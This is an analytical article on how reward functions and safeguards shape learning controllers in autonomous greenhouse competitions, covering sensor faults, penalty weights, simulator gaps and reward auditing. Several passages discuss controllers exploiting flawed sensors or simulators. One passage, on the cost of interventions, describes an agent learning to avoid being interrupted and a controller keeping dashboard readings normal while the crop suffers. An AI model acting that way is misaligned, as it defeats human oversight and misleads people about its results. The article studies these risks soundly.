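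The 2024 controllers could not directly favor plants in the middle of the greenhouse over those at the edges. One setting controlled all the lamps in a compartment, another set the watering interval for every pot, and the plant density applied to the whole crop. The controllers could only favor the middle by choosing a climate that happened to suit it better.

A farm with separate heating zones would not have this protection. In an invented example, the objective subtracts a penalty whenever the air is colder than 18 °C, and the only thermometer hangs in zone 1. The controller learns to heat zone 1 and let the other zones go cold. The penalty stays at zero even though the thermometer works perfectly. Including income from the whole harvest in the objective may discourage this, because the cold plants would earn less. The controller may still do it if the savings on heating raise the score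 more than the slightly smaller harvest lowers it.

The 2024 energy bill had a subtler weakness, because the organisers calculated the cost of heating from the difference between pipe and air temperature. With pipes at 40 °C and air at 20 °C, the formula gives 40 watts per square metre. If the thermometer wrongly read 22 °C, the formula would give 36 watts and the bill would be 10% lower. The false reading could also lead the controller to underheat the crop, and that loss could outweigh the saving. However, a controller that set the pipe temperature directly could have kept the crop warm and still benefited from the lower bill.

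The organisers also calculated electricity use from the lamp settings, assuming that lamps at half power gave half the light and used half the electricity. If the lamps gave more than half the light, a controller could have gained more light for the same calculated electricity use by dimming them. Neither possibility means that anyone exploited it, but a score can depend on a sensor or an assumption even when staff weigh the fruit by hand.

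### Did any controller exploit its sensors?

The papers on the four competitions report no controller that benefited from a drifting, badly placed or faulty sensor. Their closest parallel to the tomato-watering problem is an opportunity that nobody is known to have used.

This absence is weak evidence that sensor exploitation is rare, because the teams grew only 25 crops across the four competitions, counting both rounds of lettuce. If exploitation happened in 11% of crops and researchers always noticed it, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no cases in 25 crops. If they noticed only half the cases, the same would be true at a rate of 22%.

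They may well miss some. People soon notice a faulty sensor that stops the water, but a fault that lowers the heating bill looks like good management. The 2024 teams did not have to disclose their code, and the competition papers were written to explain profits and growing strategies, not to search for this kind of behaviour.

A better reason to think exploitation was uncommon in the competitions is that it would have been difficult. Most of the income depended on staff weighing and grading real produce, and no lamp or valve setting could change a given tomato's measured weight. The controllers also had to work on their first or second real crop, which left little opportunity to discover a sensor fault by trial and error. These conditions may not hold for a controller that learns over many seasons and is scored on camera estimates.

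Researchers could use the public 2024 dataset to check, for example, whether the calculated heat use in any compartment was implausibly low for the weather. The result would be better evidence than the lack of reports so far.

### The price of stepping in

People corrected some of the errors that the controllers could not. From 15 September 2024, the teams could not access their own software. They could follow the crop only on a public dashboard, which showed the last two days of data and summaries of energy use and costs. A team that saw a catastrophic failure on the dashboard could ask to intervene. The organisers agreed only when the entire crop was at risk, or when something completely outside the team's control had affected it.

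The organisers allowed three interventions. Restarting Trigger's irrigation clearly met the rule, since the plants would otherwise have died. Trigger's change to its harvest date is harder to classify, because the colours came from the organisers' camera but interpreting them was the team's job.

Tomatonuts also brought its harvest date forward by about 10 days because it feared that whiteflies would damage the fruit. The university's pest experts did not consider the infestation risky, but the organisers allowed the change because the algorithm had no access to the pest inspection results.

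Two of the six harvest dates were therefore human decisions, and people did not judge ripeness well either. Even after the changes, Trigger and Tomatonuts harvested on day 80, later than the other teams and at least five days after their best dates. The teams were not allowed to enter the greenhouse, so they relied on much the same images as their algorithms. A human override is less useful when the person has no better information than the controller.

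The 2024 charge was €0.10 per pot, so each intervention cost Trigger €3.34 per square metre and Tomatonuts €2.30, well above the flat €1 of 2022. Paying for the irrigation intervention was an easy decision for Trigger, because it would otherwise have lost pots worth €1.80 each.

For smaller faults, the charge for an intervention could cancel out the benefit. Tomatonuts saved roughly what it paid, since ten more days of running costs would have come to about €0.11 per pot. An intervention would have reduced IDEAS's score by almost €0.06 per square metre per day, about as much as it could have gained by harvesting on the best date. MuGrow would have paid a little under €0.05 to gain €0.09, but the organisers would probably have refused the request, because a late harvest does not put a crop at risk.

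The 2022 charges affected the results more visibly. The five teams paid for nine interventions in the second lettuce crop, though Petropoulou and colleagues do not list the reasons. Without the charge, MondayLettuce would have made a profit of €1.53 per square metre instead of losing €0.47.

There is no record of a team leaving a fault alone to avoid the charge for help. Interventions fell from nine to three between the two competitions, but the strict approval rule may explain the drop just as well as the charge does. Charging for help is reasonable in a contest about autonomy, because otherwise a team could run the greenhouse by hand. Commercial systems have their own rules for overrides, and a farm has no reason to copy this one.

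A charge for human corrections could also affect the controller itself if it became part of the objective. Leike and colleagues tested this kind of incentive in another toy problem, where an agent had to pass a square that stopped it half the time but could take a detour to press a button that prevented this. One of their two algorithms learned to press the button, because being stopped reduced its reward, while the other was indifferent to interruptions. A greenhouse controller that lost points for each human correction would gain from anything that made people less likely to step in, which could include keeping the dashboard readings normal while the crop suffered. Nothing suggests that the competition algorithms did this.

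### Fallbacks and the flood

Many sensor problems needed no intervention because the algorithms had a fallback for missing data. In 2024, for example, they could use setpoints written several days ahead. All six algorithms ran for more than two months that year without crashing.

A harsher test came in the 2020 competition, when a water pipe burst near the greenhouse and flooded all the compartments. Two members of the winning team, AuTomatoes, described the flood in an interview published by their employer, Hoogendoorn, which makes the climate computer. They said their algorithms kept running on earlier data while the team replaced all its additional sensors, which took less than two hours. They also said the team then took extra care to prevent disease and saw no harm to the crop. The interview is not a neutral source, but the team's win makes it plausible that the flood did little lasting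 damage.

The team checked everything constantly in the first two weeks, then less and less as its confidence grew. It had almost stopped checking when the pipe burst. One member said the flood brought their focus back.

Fallbacks of this kind work when a reading is missing, but they help much less when a wrong reading arrives on time and looks normal, as with Trigger's scale. Old setpoints can also do harm if they are used for too long. For example, a heating plan made for three cloudy days will overheat the greenhouse if the sun comes out.

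Limits on the controller's actions can catch some of these errors without identifying the faulty sensor. For example, the software could give every pot a minimum amount of water each day and alert a person if the controller asked for less. This minimum would sometimes overwater plants in dull weather, but it would have kept Trigger's crop alive regardless of the scale's reading.

In 2024, people still did much of this checking. Greenhouse staff inspected the compartments regularly, team members watched the dashboards, and either group could notice an odd reading that called for a repair. Maree and colleagues write that a fully autonomous greenhouse would need these checks built into its control system.

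## How is the goal written into a learning controller?

The competition organisers scored each crop once, after the last harvest, but a learning controller needs feedback far more often. If it acts every five minutes, it makes about 20,000 decisions over a 70-day crop, and a single profit figure at the end does not show which were good. The designer therefore has to break the season's profit into small rewards, and also has to find a way to include harms that have no price, such as air damp enough to cause disease.

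### From a season's profit to a five-minute reward

Costs are easy to assign to each time step, because the greenhouse uses heat, electricity and carbon dioxide continuously. Income is harder to assign because it arrives at harvest, so designers usually reward growth as it happens. If the fruit on a square metre weighs 100 grams at noon, 101 grams at 12:05 and 103 grams at 12:10, the controller gets credit for one gram and then for two. By the end of the season, these credits equal the weight of the whole crop. At a constant price, the rewards, net of costs, therefore add up to the season's profit.

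One example is the reward that van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024), in *GreenLight-Gym*, built into a free training environment for greenhouse controllers. At each five-minute step,

reward = c_f × Δf − (c_c × u_c + c_b × u_b + c_l × u_l) − P.

Here Δf is the growth in fruit weight during the step, and c_f is the price of fruit. The three u terms are the carbon dioxide, boiler heat and lamp electricity used, each multiplied by its own price c. P is a penalty that grows the further temperature, humidity or carbon dioxide is outside its allowed range. The formula leaves out the cost of moving vents and screens, which is negligible.

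The July 2026 study by van Laatum and colleagues, which combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control, uses nearly the same formula. Its version is easier to follow because it keeps the profit in euros and multiplies each violation by an explicit weight. The table shows the calculation for one step, using that study's prices and weights but invented amounts.

| Term | Amount per m² in five minutes | Price or weight | Reward (cents) |
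|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit growth | 0.075 g of dry matter, or about 1.25 g of fresh tomato | €20 per kg of dry matter | +0.150 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.6 g | €0.30 per kg | −0.018 |
| Heat | 0.002 kWh | €0.09 per kWh | −0.018 |
| Lamps | 0.005 kWh | €0.20 per kWh | −0.100 |
| Penalty | Humidity of 92%, two points above the limit | €0.0007 per point | −0.140 |
| Total | | | −0.126 |

Without the penalty, the step would have made a profit of 0.014 cents. The penalty for two points of excess humidity turns that into a loss nine times as large. Over millions of steps in the simulator, the controller shifts towards actions that lead to higher rewards.

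The conversion works only if the price per gram is constant. In the 2024 competition, ripe fruit beyond 150 grams per pot earned nothing. A controller trained to maximise fruit weight times price would still have been rewarded for that extra fruit, so the reward would have needed the same ceiling.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also give later rewards less weight, multiplying each reward by a discount factor slightly below one for every step into the future. The July 2026 study used a factor of 0.995, so a euro earned 24 hours later counts as 24 cents. As a rule of thumb, a controller with that factor looks ahead 1 ÷ (1 − 0.995) = 200 steps, or roughly 16 hours. The GreenLight-Gym experiments used 0.9631, so by the same rule their controller looks ahead little more than two hours.

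Discounting counts later rewards for less, although tomatoes do not lose value in this way. Van Laatum and colleagues used it because training on undiscounted rewards over long periods tends to be unstable, and they accept that the discounted sum is only a stand-in for the real goal. Rewarding growth immediately offsets part of the discounting, since the reward no longer arrives weeks later. But the controller would still undervalue a warm night whose benefit appears several days later.

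A reward of this kind can produce sensible behaviour. In the GreenLight-Gym paper, van Laatum and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on 60 simulated spring days and compared them with a controller that followed fixed rules. The rule-based controller lost about €5 per square metre or more, while both learned controllers made a profit. The learned controllers hardly used the lamps, because lamplight cost more than it earned. This fits the earlier calculation for the 2024 competition, in which lamplight at the same electricity price cost about €3 per kilogram of tomatoes. The simulated tomatoes sold for €1.60 per kilogram. However, the rule-based controller was easy to beat, because it switched the lamps on at midnight and left them on until 18:00 unless the day was sunny. Van Laatum and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned rules would have been more competitive.

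### What the penalty weight does

When a limit is written into the reward as a penalty, the controller may break it whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts. The penalty's weight therefore determines how strictly the controller keeps to the limit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the humidity limit is 90% and that on a damp night the humidity will reach 95% if the controller does nothing. Drying the air by one point, through venting and heating, costs 0.3 cents per square metre per hour. The controller cannot predict humidity exactly, and the result is equally likely to be on target, four points above it or four points below. Each point above 90% causes an average of 0.5 cents' worth of disease damage per hour, but the controller receives no information about this cost.

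| Penalty weight (cents per point per hour) | Most rewarding target | Cost of drying (cents per hour) | Average excess humidity (points) | Drying plus real damage (cents per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 86% | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

With the smallest weight, the controller does nothing and breaks the limit all night, because each point of drying costs more than the penalty it avoids. With the largest, it dries the air to four points below the limit so that even an unlucky hour causes no violation. This wastes heat, because the last four points of drying cost 1.2 cents and prevent only 0.7 cents of damage. The largest weight prevents every violation but is the most expensive of the three.

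The right weight is therefore the expected cost of the damage, which growers and researchers find hard to estimate. In the July 2026 study, van Laatum and colleagues avoided estimating what damp air does to tomatoes by keeping the penalties at the same order of magnitude as the profit. Their humidity weight works out at 0.84 cents per point per hour. On the invented night above, that weight would lead to a target of 90%, but a slightly higher one would lead to 86%.

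The weights also determine how violations of different limits compare. In the July 2026 study, one degree too warm carries the same penalty as seven points of excess humidity or 100 parts per million of excess carbon dioxide. GreenLight-Gym has no explicit weights, but its rescaling has the same effect. Its designers set a minimum and maximum for each penalty by hand and converted that range to a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the maximum for humidity would have halved the penalty for each excess point.

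Designers also choose the limits. GreenLight-Gym allows temperatures up to 34 °C, while the July 2026 study, which simulates tomatoes in the same greenhouse model, penalises anything above 25 °C. At 30 °C, a controller would incur no penalty in GreenLight-Gym but would lose 2.5 cents every five minutes in the 2026 study, far more than the fruit could earn in that time.

We have little evidence from real plants about how much the weights matter. Yu and colleagues used the same weights in both basil runs, so their trial cannot show how much of the lost harvest a lower weight on lamp power would have saved.

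### A budget for violations

An alternative is to limit violations separately instead of including them in the profit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the controller maximises one quantity, here profit, while keeping the expected total of another, here violations, below a set limit. The grower chooses that limit for the season, and an algorithm searches for the penalty weight that meets it.

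Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied this to a simulated winter lettuce crop in a study from September 2026. Each season lasted 40 days, and the controller set the heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide every half hour. Training worked as follows:

1. At each step, the program measures how far the climate lies outside the allowed ranges: 10 to 20 °C, 500 to 1,600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and at most 80% humidity. It multiplies each excess by a fixed constant and adds the results to get the violation.
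2. The controller trains on a reward equal to profit minus λ times the violation. The multiplier λ starts at 1.
3. After every four simulated seasons, the program compares the total violation per season with the budget, which was 0.7.
4. It then adds 0.01 × (total violation − 0.7) to λ. Going over budget makes violations more expensive, and staying under it makes them cheaper.
5. Training continues with the new λ.

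If the total is 0.858, for example, λ rises from 1 to 1.0016. Each step is small, but training allowed about 500 of them. λ is the Lagrange multiplier described earlier for the minimum-yield contract. Once it settles, it is roughly the profit the grower gives up for each unit the budget is tightened.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary fixed penalty. They also made two changes unrelated to the budget. They used a new kind of neural network, in which each connection learns a curve instead of a single number, and they gave the controller the time of day as an input. Profits are in euros per square metre over the 40 days, with the spread between runs.

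| Controller | Profit | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.782 ± 0.146 | 0.858 |
| Budget only | 3.543 ± 0.061 | 0.695 |
| Budget and new network | 3.635 ± 0.064 | 0.712 |
| Budget and time of day | 3.755 ± 0.165 | 0.710 |
| Budget and both changes | 3.892 ± 0.147 | 0.698 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last row, where violations fell by 19% and profit rose by 3%. The budget clearly worked, since all four versions ended close to 0.7. The rise in profit is less convincing, because it was only €0.11, less than the spread between runs, and it came from the other two changes. The budget alone reduced profit by 6%, as expected from a stricter limit. A fairer comparison would have been with a fixed penalty that also used the new network and the time of day, since the training curves suggest that both additions help even without a budget.

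They also tested only one fixed penalty. A larger one would probably have reduced violations as well, so the main benefit of the budget may be that the designer doesn't have to search for the right penalty weight by hand. The designer still has to choose the constants in step 1, which set the relative weights of heat, humidity and carbon dioxide. Liu and colleagues took theirs unchanged from earlier work by van Laatum's group.

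A budget of 0.7 is almost as hard for a grower to interpret as a weight. With the study's constant of 0.0007 per point of humidity, and every half hour counted equally, it allows 500 hours at one point above the limit, or 25 hours at 20 points above, when the air is completely saturated. A controller could therefore keep the climate perfect for 39 days, leave the lettuces soaking wet for the other 25 hours, and stay within budget. Nearly five hours at 35 °C would also fit. With a fungus that needs a long wet spell to infect a leaf, that one wet day could do much more harm than many slightly damp ones.

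This weakness comes from adding up violations, and a penalty that grows at a fixed rate with the excess has it too. A designer could add a separate limit on the worst hour or the longest wet spell. Liu and colleagues mention safety filters that check every action before it takes effect, but note that these usually need a very accurate model of the greenhouse.

The budget also applies to the average season. The mean was 0.698 and the spread between runs was 0.029, so many individual runs probably went over 0.7.

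### How a planner handles limits

Model predictive control can treat limits on temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide as conditions that every plan must meet. The model predicts all three at each step of a possible plan, and the planner accepts only plans whose predictions all stay within range. As long as such a plan exists, the limits need no weights in the objective.

Sometimes no plan can meet every limit. A greenhouse without active cooling cannot stay below 25 °C on a hot day, so a planner with that as a strict limit would return no plan. Designers avoid this with slack variables, which let the planner exceed a limit but add a very large penalty for doing so. If the humidity limit is 70% and no plan can keep humidity below 72%, the slack is at least two percentage points, and the planner looks for a plan that keeps it that small.

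This brings back the penalty weight, though it can be set so high that the planner exceeds a limit only when it has to. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control*, Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues (2024) simulated a lettuce greenhouse in which the planner initially penalised one point of excess humidity for 15 minutes as heavily as the loss of 14 grams of dry lettuce per square metre, about a tenth of a whole crop.

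A high penalty for breaking the limits does not help if the predictions are wrong. Mallick and colleagues gave their planners a model in which each of the 28 parameters could be off by up to 20%. An ordinary planner broke the limits badly, even though its plans looked acceptable according to this faulty model. A more cautious planner that considered several versions of the model at once reduced the violations, but they remained high, and considering more versions led to noticeably less lettuce.

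### What hybrids gain

Mallick and colleagues' own method keeps the planner and uses reinforcement learning to adjust its weights and model parameters. After each simulated 40-day crop, the algorithm changes them by up to 5%, depending on how the crop turned out. In the first crop, humidity was above the limit almost the whole time. After 100 crops, it exceeded the limit only a few times and soon came back down.

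In the final test, only an ideal planner that knew the true model had fewer violations than the hybrid, and the difference was small. The hybrid also made more profit than reinforcement learning alone. The ordinary planner appeared to earn more than the hybrid only because the simulated lettuce grew unrealistically well in air that broke the limits.

The main practical obstacle is time, because 100 crops of 40 days would take 11 years in a real greenhouse. A grower would have to do most of the learning in a simulator, and the simulator's errors would become part of the controller. The learning also does not aim to make the model accurate. Mallick and colleagues point out that the model with the smallest prediction errors does not necessarily lead to the best control, so a grower should not read the adjusted parameters as facts about the greenhouse.

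The July 2026 study combined the two methods differently. Every five minutes, the learned policy proposes actions for the next hour. The planner then searches for a better plan that would leave the greenhouse and crop in nearly the same state as the policy's plan. This requirement makes the planner account for the longer term, since a plan that saved heat by sacrificing growth would leave them in a different state. The program scores both plans with the same formula and carries out the first action of the better one.

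On 25 days of unfamiliar weather, the hybrid scored an average of €0.048 per square metre per day more than the learned policy and €0.156 more than the planner alone. These amounts are a better guide than the percentages quoted earlier, because the planner alone made a loss and an 80% improvement on a negative score has no clear meaning. Under the planner alone, fruit brought in €0.063 a day and electricity for the lamps cost about €0.065.

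Only about half of the hybrid's €0.048 gain over the learned policy is money. The hybrid earned as much from fruit but spent 27% less on heating and 12% less on lighting. The other half comes from avoiding penalties, mainly for humidity, and its size depends on the weights the designers chose. Nearly all of the hybrid's gain over the planner alone is actual profit.

When van Laatum and colleagues skipped the comparison of the two plans and always used the planner's, the score on a test day fell by 12% and the penalties almost doubled. The planner had to stop its calculations early to keep up, so it sometimes returned a poor plan. These results assume perfect weather forecasts and perfect knowledge of the greenhouse, and the researchers call them an upper bound.

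### A safeguard that kept the lamps on

Designers can also restrict a controller's actions directly, whatever its reward. HortiDaily reports that several teams in the 2024 competition did this, including MuGrow, whose lighting restrictions kept the lamps on when the crop did not need them. In MuGrow's controller, also a hybrid, a planner chose the climate and reinforcement learning set long-term targets.

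The sensor company Gardin, a member of MuGrow, similarly reports in *WUR Autonomous Greenhouse* that conservative safety constraints kept the daily amount of light far too high, and that this and poor irrigation stressed the plants. Gardin has an interest in blaming the constraints, because they overruled the sensor it sells, but the measurements by Maree and colleagues fit its account. MuGrow's crop received 17.0 moles of light per square metre per day, compared with 9.6 to 13.2 for the others, and produced the least fruit per mole. Maree and colleagues suspect that a shortage of carbon dioxide or water prevented the plants from using the extra light.

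The competition's prices allow a rough estimate of what this cost. A mole of lamplight took 0.087 kWh of electricity, which cost 1.7 to 2.6 cents. If MuGrow had used 13.2 moles a day, like the next-brightest compartment, it would have saved between 6.6 and 9.9 cents per square metre per day. Replacing the lamps' warmth with heat from the pipes would have cost up to 3 cents of that. The remaining 4 to 7 cents is a lot compared with the team's net profit of 18 cents. The estimate assumes that the harvest would have been just as large.

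MuGrow's second safeguard of this kind was a set of limits on its image-recognition software. Gardin says the limits were too strict and made the team harvest late, which by the earlier estimate cost it about 9 cents per square metre per day.

The safeguards' cost is visible in the accounts, but nobody knows what the algorithms would have done without them, so the team was not necessarily wrong to include them. Trigger's irrigation, which had no minimum, stopped altogether. A safeguard against too little light could have been cheaper if it had depended on the crop's condition, or if the software had recorded each time the safeguard overruled the planner and what the extra electricity cost. With those records, the team could have loosened the restriction during the trial crop, before the rules locked the team out of its own software.

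## Can a controller earn a high score from what the simulator leaves out?

A reward can include only what the simulator calculates. If damp air never causes disease in the simulated tomatoes, a controller can keep the greenhouse damp for thousands of simulated days without losing income. The policy it learns may then fail on a real crop, even if the designer set every price correctly.

### What the models omit

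KASPRO and INTKAM leave out pests, diseases and shortages of water or nutrients, and GreenLight does not link disease to yield. GreenLight also lacks the heat buffer and the combined heat and power unit that commercial greenhouses typically have, so a controller trained on it cannot learn to store the day's surplus heat for the night. *LettuceVisSim* (Zhu, van 't Ooster and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known lettuce model that calculates growth from temperature, light, carbon dioxide and plant density, and has no term for humidity or water.

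These simplifications are reasonable because outbreaks are hard to predict and a training simulator has to be fast. GreenLight-Gym simulates about six days of greenhouse time per second.

But a simulator in which drippers never clog also gives a controller no reward for caution, because a crop with reserves scores no higher than one that is barely coping. Maree and colleagues point out that a robust crop is essential when something unexpected happens, such as extreme weather or a clogged irrigation system, and that nobody yet knows how to build robustness into an algorithm's objective.

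### Why closed vents look profitable

Suppose keeping the air dry takes six hours of venting a day, which requires 20 extra watts of heat per square metre and lets 10 grams of carbon dioxide escape. (These amounts are invented.) At the 2024 prices, this costs 1.4 cents a day, or €0.97 per square metre over a 70-day crop. In the simulator, a controller that keeps the vents shut avoids this entire cost, and the extra carbon dioxide makes the plants grow a little faster.

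On a real crop, growers have to weigh the saving against the risk of grey mould. With 30 pots per square metre at €1.80 each, an outbreak that ruined a quarter of them would cost €13.50 per square metre. Closed vents are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of an outbreak by less than about 7 percentage points. Growers have to judge that chance from experience, but in a simulator that doesn't model disease it is always zero.

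Van Laatum and colleagues give the same example in their paper on GreenLight-Gym, warning that a mismatch between model and greenhouse "could yield high rewards in unfavorable states" if the controller pursues only profit. This is one reason designers add the humidity penalties described in the previous section, which are their guess at the effects of biology missing from the model.

Keeping the vents closed can work with real tomatoes. René Beerkens, a member of the 2020 winning team, AuTomatoes, said in the Hoogendoorn interview that the team trapped carbon dioxide inside "by keeping the vents as closed as possible". The simulator, however, has no penalty for keeping them closed too much.

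The closest thing to a documented case comes from Mallick and colleagues' lettuce simulations, where the ordinary planner's apparent extra profit came from air conditions outside the limits. The planner broke the limits because its model was wrong, not because it had learned to seek out those conditions, and the simulated crop did well anyway.

A controller that searches for high scores is more likely to choose strategies that the simulator overrates, and the overestimate tends to grow as it compares more strategies. Suppose every strategy really earns €5.00 per square metre, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of €0.50. The best of ten strategies will appear to earn about €5.77, and the best of 200 about €6.37.

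It is debatable whether this counts as specification gaming. The stated objective may be exactly what the grower wants, and a policy that lets the crop rot would earn less real profit, as would one misled by a broken thermometer. But during training the score comes only from the simulator, so the controller is not penalized for the error. It might eventually correct the error if it kept learning from real harvests, but not if its training ended in the simulator.

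### Auditing how a controller earned its score

A controller's total score does not show whether it grew tomatoes well or benefited from a flaw in the simulator. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (Bie, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes three checks and tests them in GreenLight-Gym.

The first is to split part of the reward into seven named components, which cover temperature, carbon dioxide, humidity, lamps, screens and how hard the equipment works. The humidity component, for example, gives a small bonus when the vapour pressure deficit is between 0.5 and 1.2 kilopascals, and rewards opening the vents when the air is damper than that. In training, the components together had a weight of 0.3, and GreenLight-Gym's usual reward had 0.7.

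Bie and colleagues then scored the trained tomato controllers on the usual reward alone. Controllers trained with the components averaged 169.5 over three runs, and those trained without them averaged 168.8. The difference is slightly smaller than the spread between runs, so the components probably didn't lower the score, but they may not have raised it either.

If the ordinary controllers had earned much of their score from damp air, the controllers given a bonus for drier air should have scored lower. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence against heavy exploitation. But these controllers could make only limited adjustments to the actions of a rule-based controller, so they had little room to exploit anything.

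The second check is to fit the simulator to a real greenhouse. Bie and colleagues used GreenLight to replay the actions logged in four compartments during the 2020 competition, then compared the simulated climate with the measured one. They tried 24 sets of values for 12 parameters, such as the size of the vents and the capacity of the boiler, and kept one set for all four compartments. The table shows how much the typical error fell on hours they had not used to choose the values. A minus sign means the error grew.

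| Compartment | CO₂ (ppm) | Relative humidity (points) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuTomatoes | 1,759 | 6.4 | −0.83 |
| AiCU | 113 | 4.2 | −0.03 |
| Growers (reference) | 91 | 4.3 | 0.84 |
| DIGILOG | 63 | 2.2 | 0.65 |

The headline result is that the carbon dioxide error fell by an average of 563 parts per million. That average counts three compartments twice, because two ways of preparing the data gave identical results for them. Counting each compartment once gives 506, and leaving out AuTomatoes gives 89.

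Before the fitting, the simulated carbon dioxide in the AuTomatoes compartment was typically wrong by at least 1,759 parts per million, about twice the concentration that growers often aim for. AuTomatoes kept its vents as closed as possible, so the standard simulator may have been least accurate for the kind of strategy that a profit-maximizing controller would tend to use. The evidence is thin because it comes from only a day and a half of data. Some of the logged dosing was also inferred from setpoints, so the replay may have added too much gas.

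Bie and colleagues also trained new controllers in the fitted simulator. These scored about 89 with either reward, compared with about 169 in the standard simulator. The two scores are not comparable because the simulators describe different greenhouses, so the drop of nearly half cannot be attributed to the standard simulator's flaws. The fitted simulator has different vents, a different boiler and a different carbon dioxide supply, any of which could change what a good controller can earn. Its floor is also 15 square metres, while the real compartments had 96, a size outside the range of the search. Bie and colleagues say that the fitted values should not be read as estimates of the real equipment.

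A better test for exploitation would be to run the controllers that scored 169, unchanged, in the fitted simulator. If they did much worse there than controllers trained in it, some of their skill would have depended on the first simulator's errors.

The third check is to approximate each learned action with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about conditions such as daylight and humidity. R² measures the fit and equals 1 when the tree reproduces the controller's choices perfectly. In the standard simulator, the named components made several actions easier to summarise. R² rose from 0.65 to 0.84 for the energy screen, from 0.63 to 0.84 for the lamps, and from 0.59 to 0.75 for the blackout screen. In the fitted simulator, the advantage disappeared, and R² averaged about 0.94 for both rewards.

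A grower could read such a tree and object to it. With both rewards, wind speed was the most important input for the lamps, though most growers would expect it to be daylight. Wind may just have coincided with dull weather in the simulated days, but growers would have reason to question the rule before using it on a crop. A simple rule such as "keep the vents shut" can still be unsafe, even though it is easy to read.

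Bie and colleagues also calculated the components for real competition crops to see whether compartments with better scores had better yields. For the six cucumber compartments of 2018, the rank correlation was 0.83, and chance alone would produce one at least that high about 6% of the time. The correlation was 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. The components therefore describe a well-regulated climate but explain little of the difference in yield between tomato crops.

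In the audit, the temperature scores of the simulated and real greenhouses at first seemed to differ by about five points. Nearly all of this difference came from comparing the sum of 96 quarter-hour scores with a single daily score. After correction, the difference was at most 0.1 points.

All the controllers in the study ran only in simulation. Bie and colleagues present the audit as a check to run before a greenhouse trial. They do not claim that it raises yields or that it caught a controller exploiting a flaw.

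### Virtual qualifying rounds

Competition teams had to grow a virtual crop to win a place in a real greenhouse. The simulator calculated the profit in these rounds, so a team that found a quirk in the simulator had a strong incentive to exploit it.

In the 2019 round, 21 teams had 24 hours to make as much profit as possible from virtual tomatoes. Beerkens said the task challenged the AuTomatoes team "to think like a model". The team focused on raising production and cutting costs, and its first results were good except for Brix, a measure of the sugar in the juice. When it discovered how strongly Brix affected the price, it changed its strategy and took the fifth and last qualifying place.

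The formula included Brix from the start, so AuTomatoes had not exploited anything. The team overlooked the term and lost money until it noticed. If the formula had left out Brix, the team would have had no losses to warn it, and its original strategy would have looked excellent.

The lettuce competition began with an online round in 2021. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, describe how their team, AggieAI, came second of 46. They used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from earlier attempts which settings are likely to be profitable and tries those next. The round had four simulators with different weather, greenhouses and lettuce varieties. The fourth, D, decided the ranking, and each team could run it only 200 times, within one hour. These were AggieAI's best settings:

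| Simulator | Night heating setpoint (°C) | Day heating setpoint (°C) | Lamp intensity | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 26 | 0 | 4.94 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 64 | 4.71 |
| C | 3 | 20 | 0 | 7.97 |
| D | 6 | 19.5 | 3 | 8.00 |

AggieAI's settings use almost no lamplight in three of the four simulators, and growing without lamps worked in at least one real season, when Koala won the second lettuce crop of 2022 that way. The night setpoints are harder to judge. A setpoint of 3 °C practically turns the heating off, although the air may stay much warmer than that. Lettuce tolerates cool nights, so this could be good optimisation. But an unheated greenhouse also gets damp, which encourages disease, and if the lettuce model left disease out, the search would have counted the savings on heating but not that risk. AggieAI did not reach the final, so its settings were never tested on a real crop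 there.

Seventeen teams competed for places in the final in a second virtual round in November 2021, again with a 24-hour limit. Profit counted for 60% of the score and a jury's assessment of the AI approach for 40%. The organisers noted in their press release, in Greenhouse Canada's *Winners emerge from second phase of autonomous greenhouse challenge* (2021), that the virtual crop "sometimes reacted differently than expected in a practical situation".

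CVA won that round with 87 points but came fourth of the five teams in the greenhouse. Koala, which had earned a wild card in the earlier phase, came first there. DigitalCucumbers finished second both times. Five teams are too few to show whether virtual success predicts real success, and the jury's marks make the comparison harder. A clearer warning is that no team made money on its first real lettuce crop.

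In 2024, 23 teams entered the virtual round, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Fourth Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge started*. Several finalists then had trouble moving to real plants. Tomatonuts, which came last, acknowledged a significant difference between simulation and greenhouse, HortiDaily reports. The team used the most heat but had the lowest average temperature, possibly because of that difference. Trigger found that it knew too little about the greenhouse's technical systems. MuGrow told VerticalFarmDaily that it had built its system in a few months and could not test it in that greenhouse beforehand, although it had tested its sensors elsewhere.

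People also supplied some of what the models lacked, as when AgriFusion kept its plants far apart for fear of pests.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

One approach is to learn the simulator from data instead of writing it by hand. AggieAI considered this for lettuce, but the network's errors built up as it predicted further ahead. Predictions 20 steps ahead were already clearly worse than predictions one step ahead, and a whole crop took about 1,000 steps, so the team dropped the idea.

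In *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) tried to make a controller less dependent on errors in its simulator. They trained several models of a tomato greenhouse on different subsets of the data and picked one at random for each simulated step, so that the controller could not rely on the quirks of a single model. They also barred implausible states, such as excessive temperatures, and discarded the 20% of simulated experiences with the highest rewards before the controller could learn from them.

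Discarding the best results removes those most likely to contain an error that raised their score. It also removes some good strategies, and the controller's performance dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues discarded more than a fifth of the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested the controllers in a separate commercial simulator. With humidity fixed at 90%, the cautious controller kept 74% of its normal harvest, compared with 68% for one that had learned from everything. A second simulator is a useful check because it is unlikely to have all the same errors as the first, but it cannot reveal an omission that both share, and it can have odd features of its own. When the researchers set the sunlight outside to zero, the simulated crop kept 82% of its normal harvest. A real tomato crop would do that only if the darkness was brief or lamps replaced the sun.

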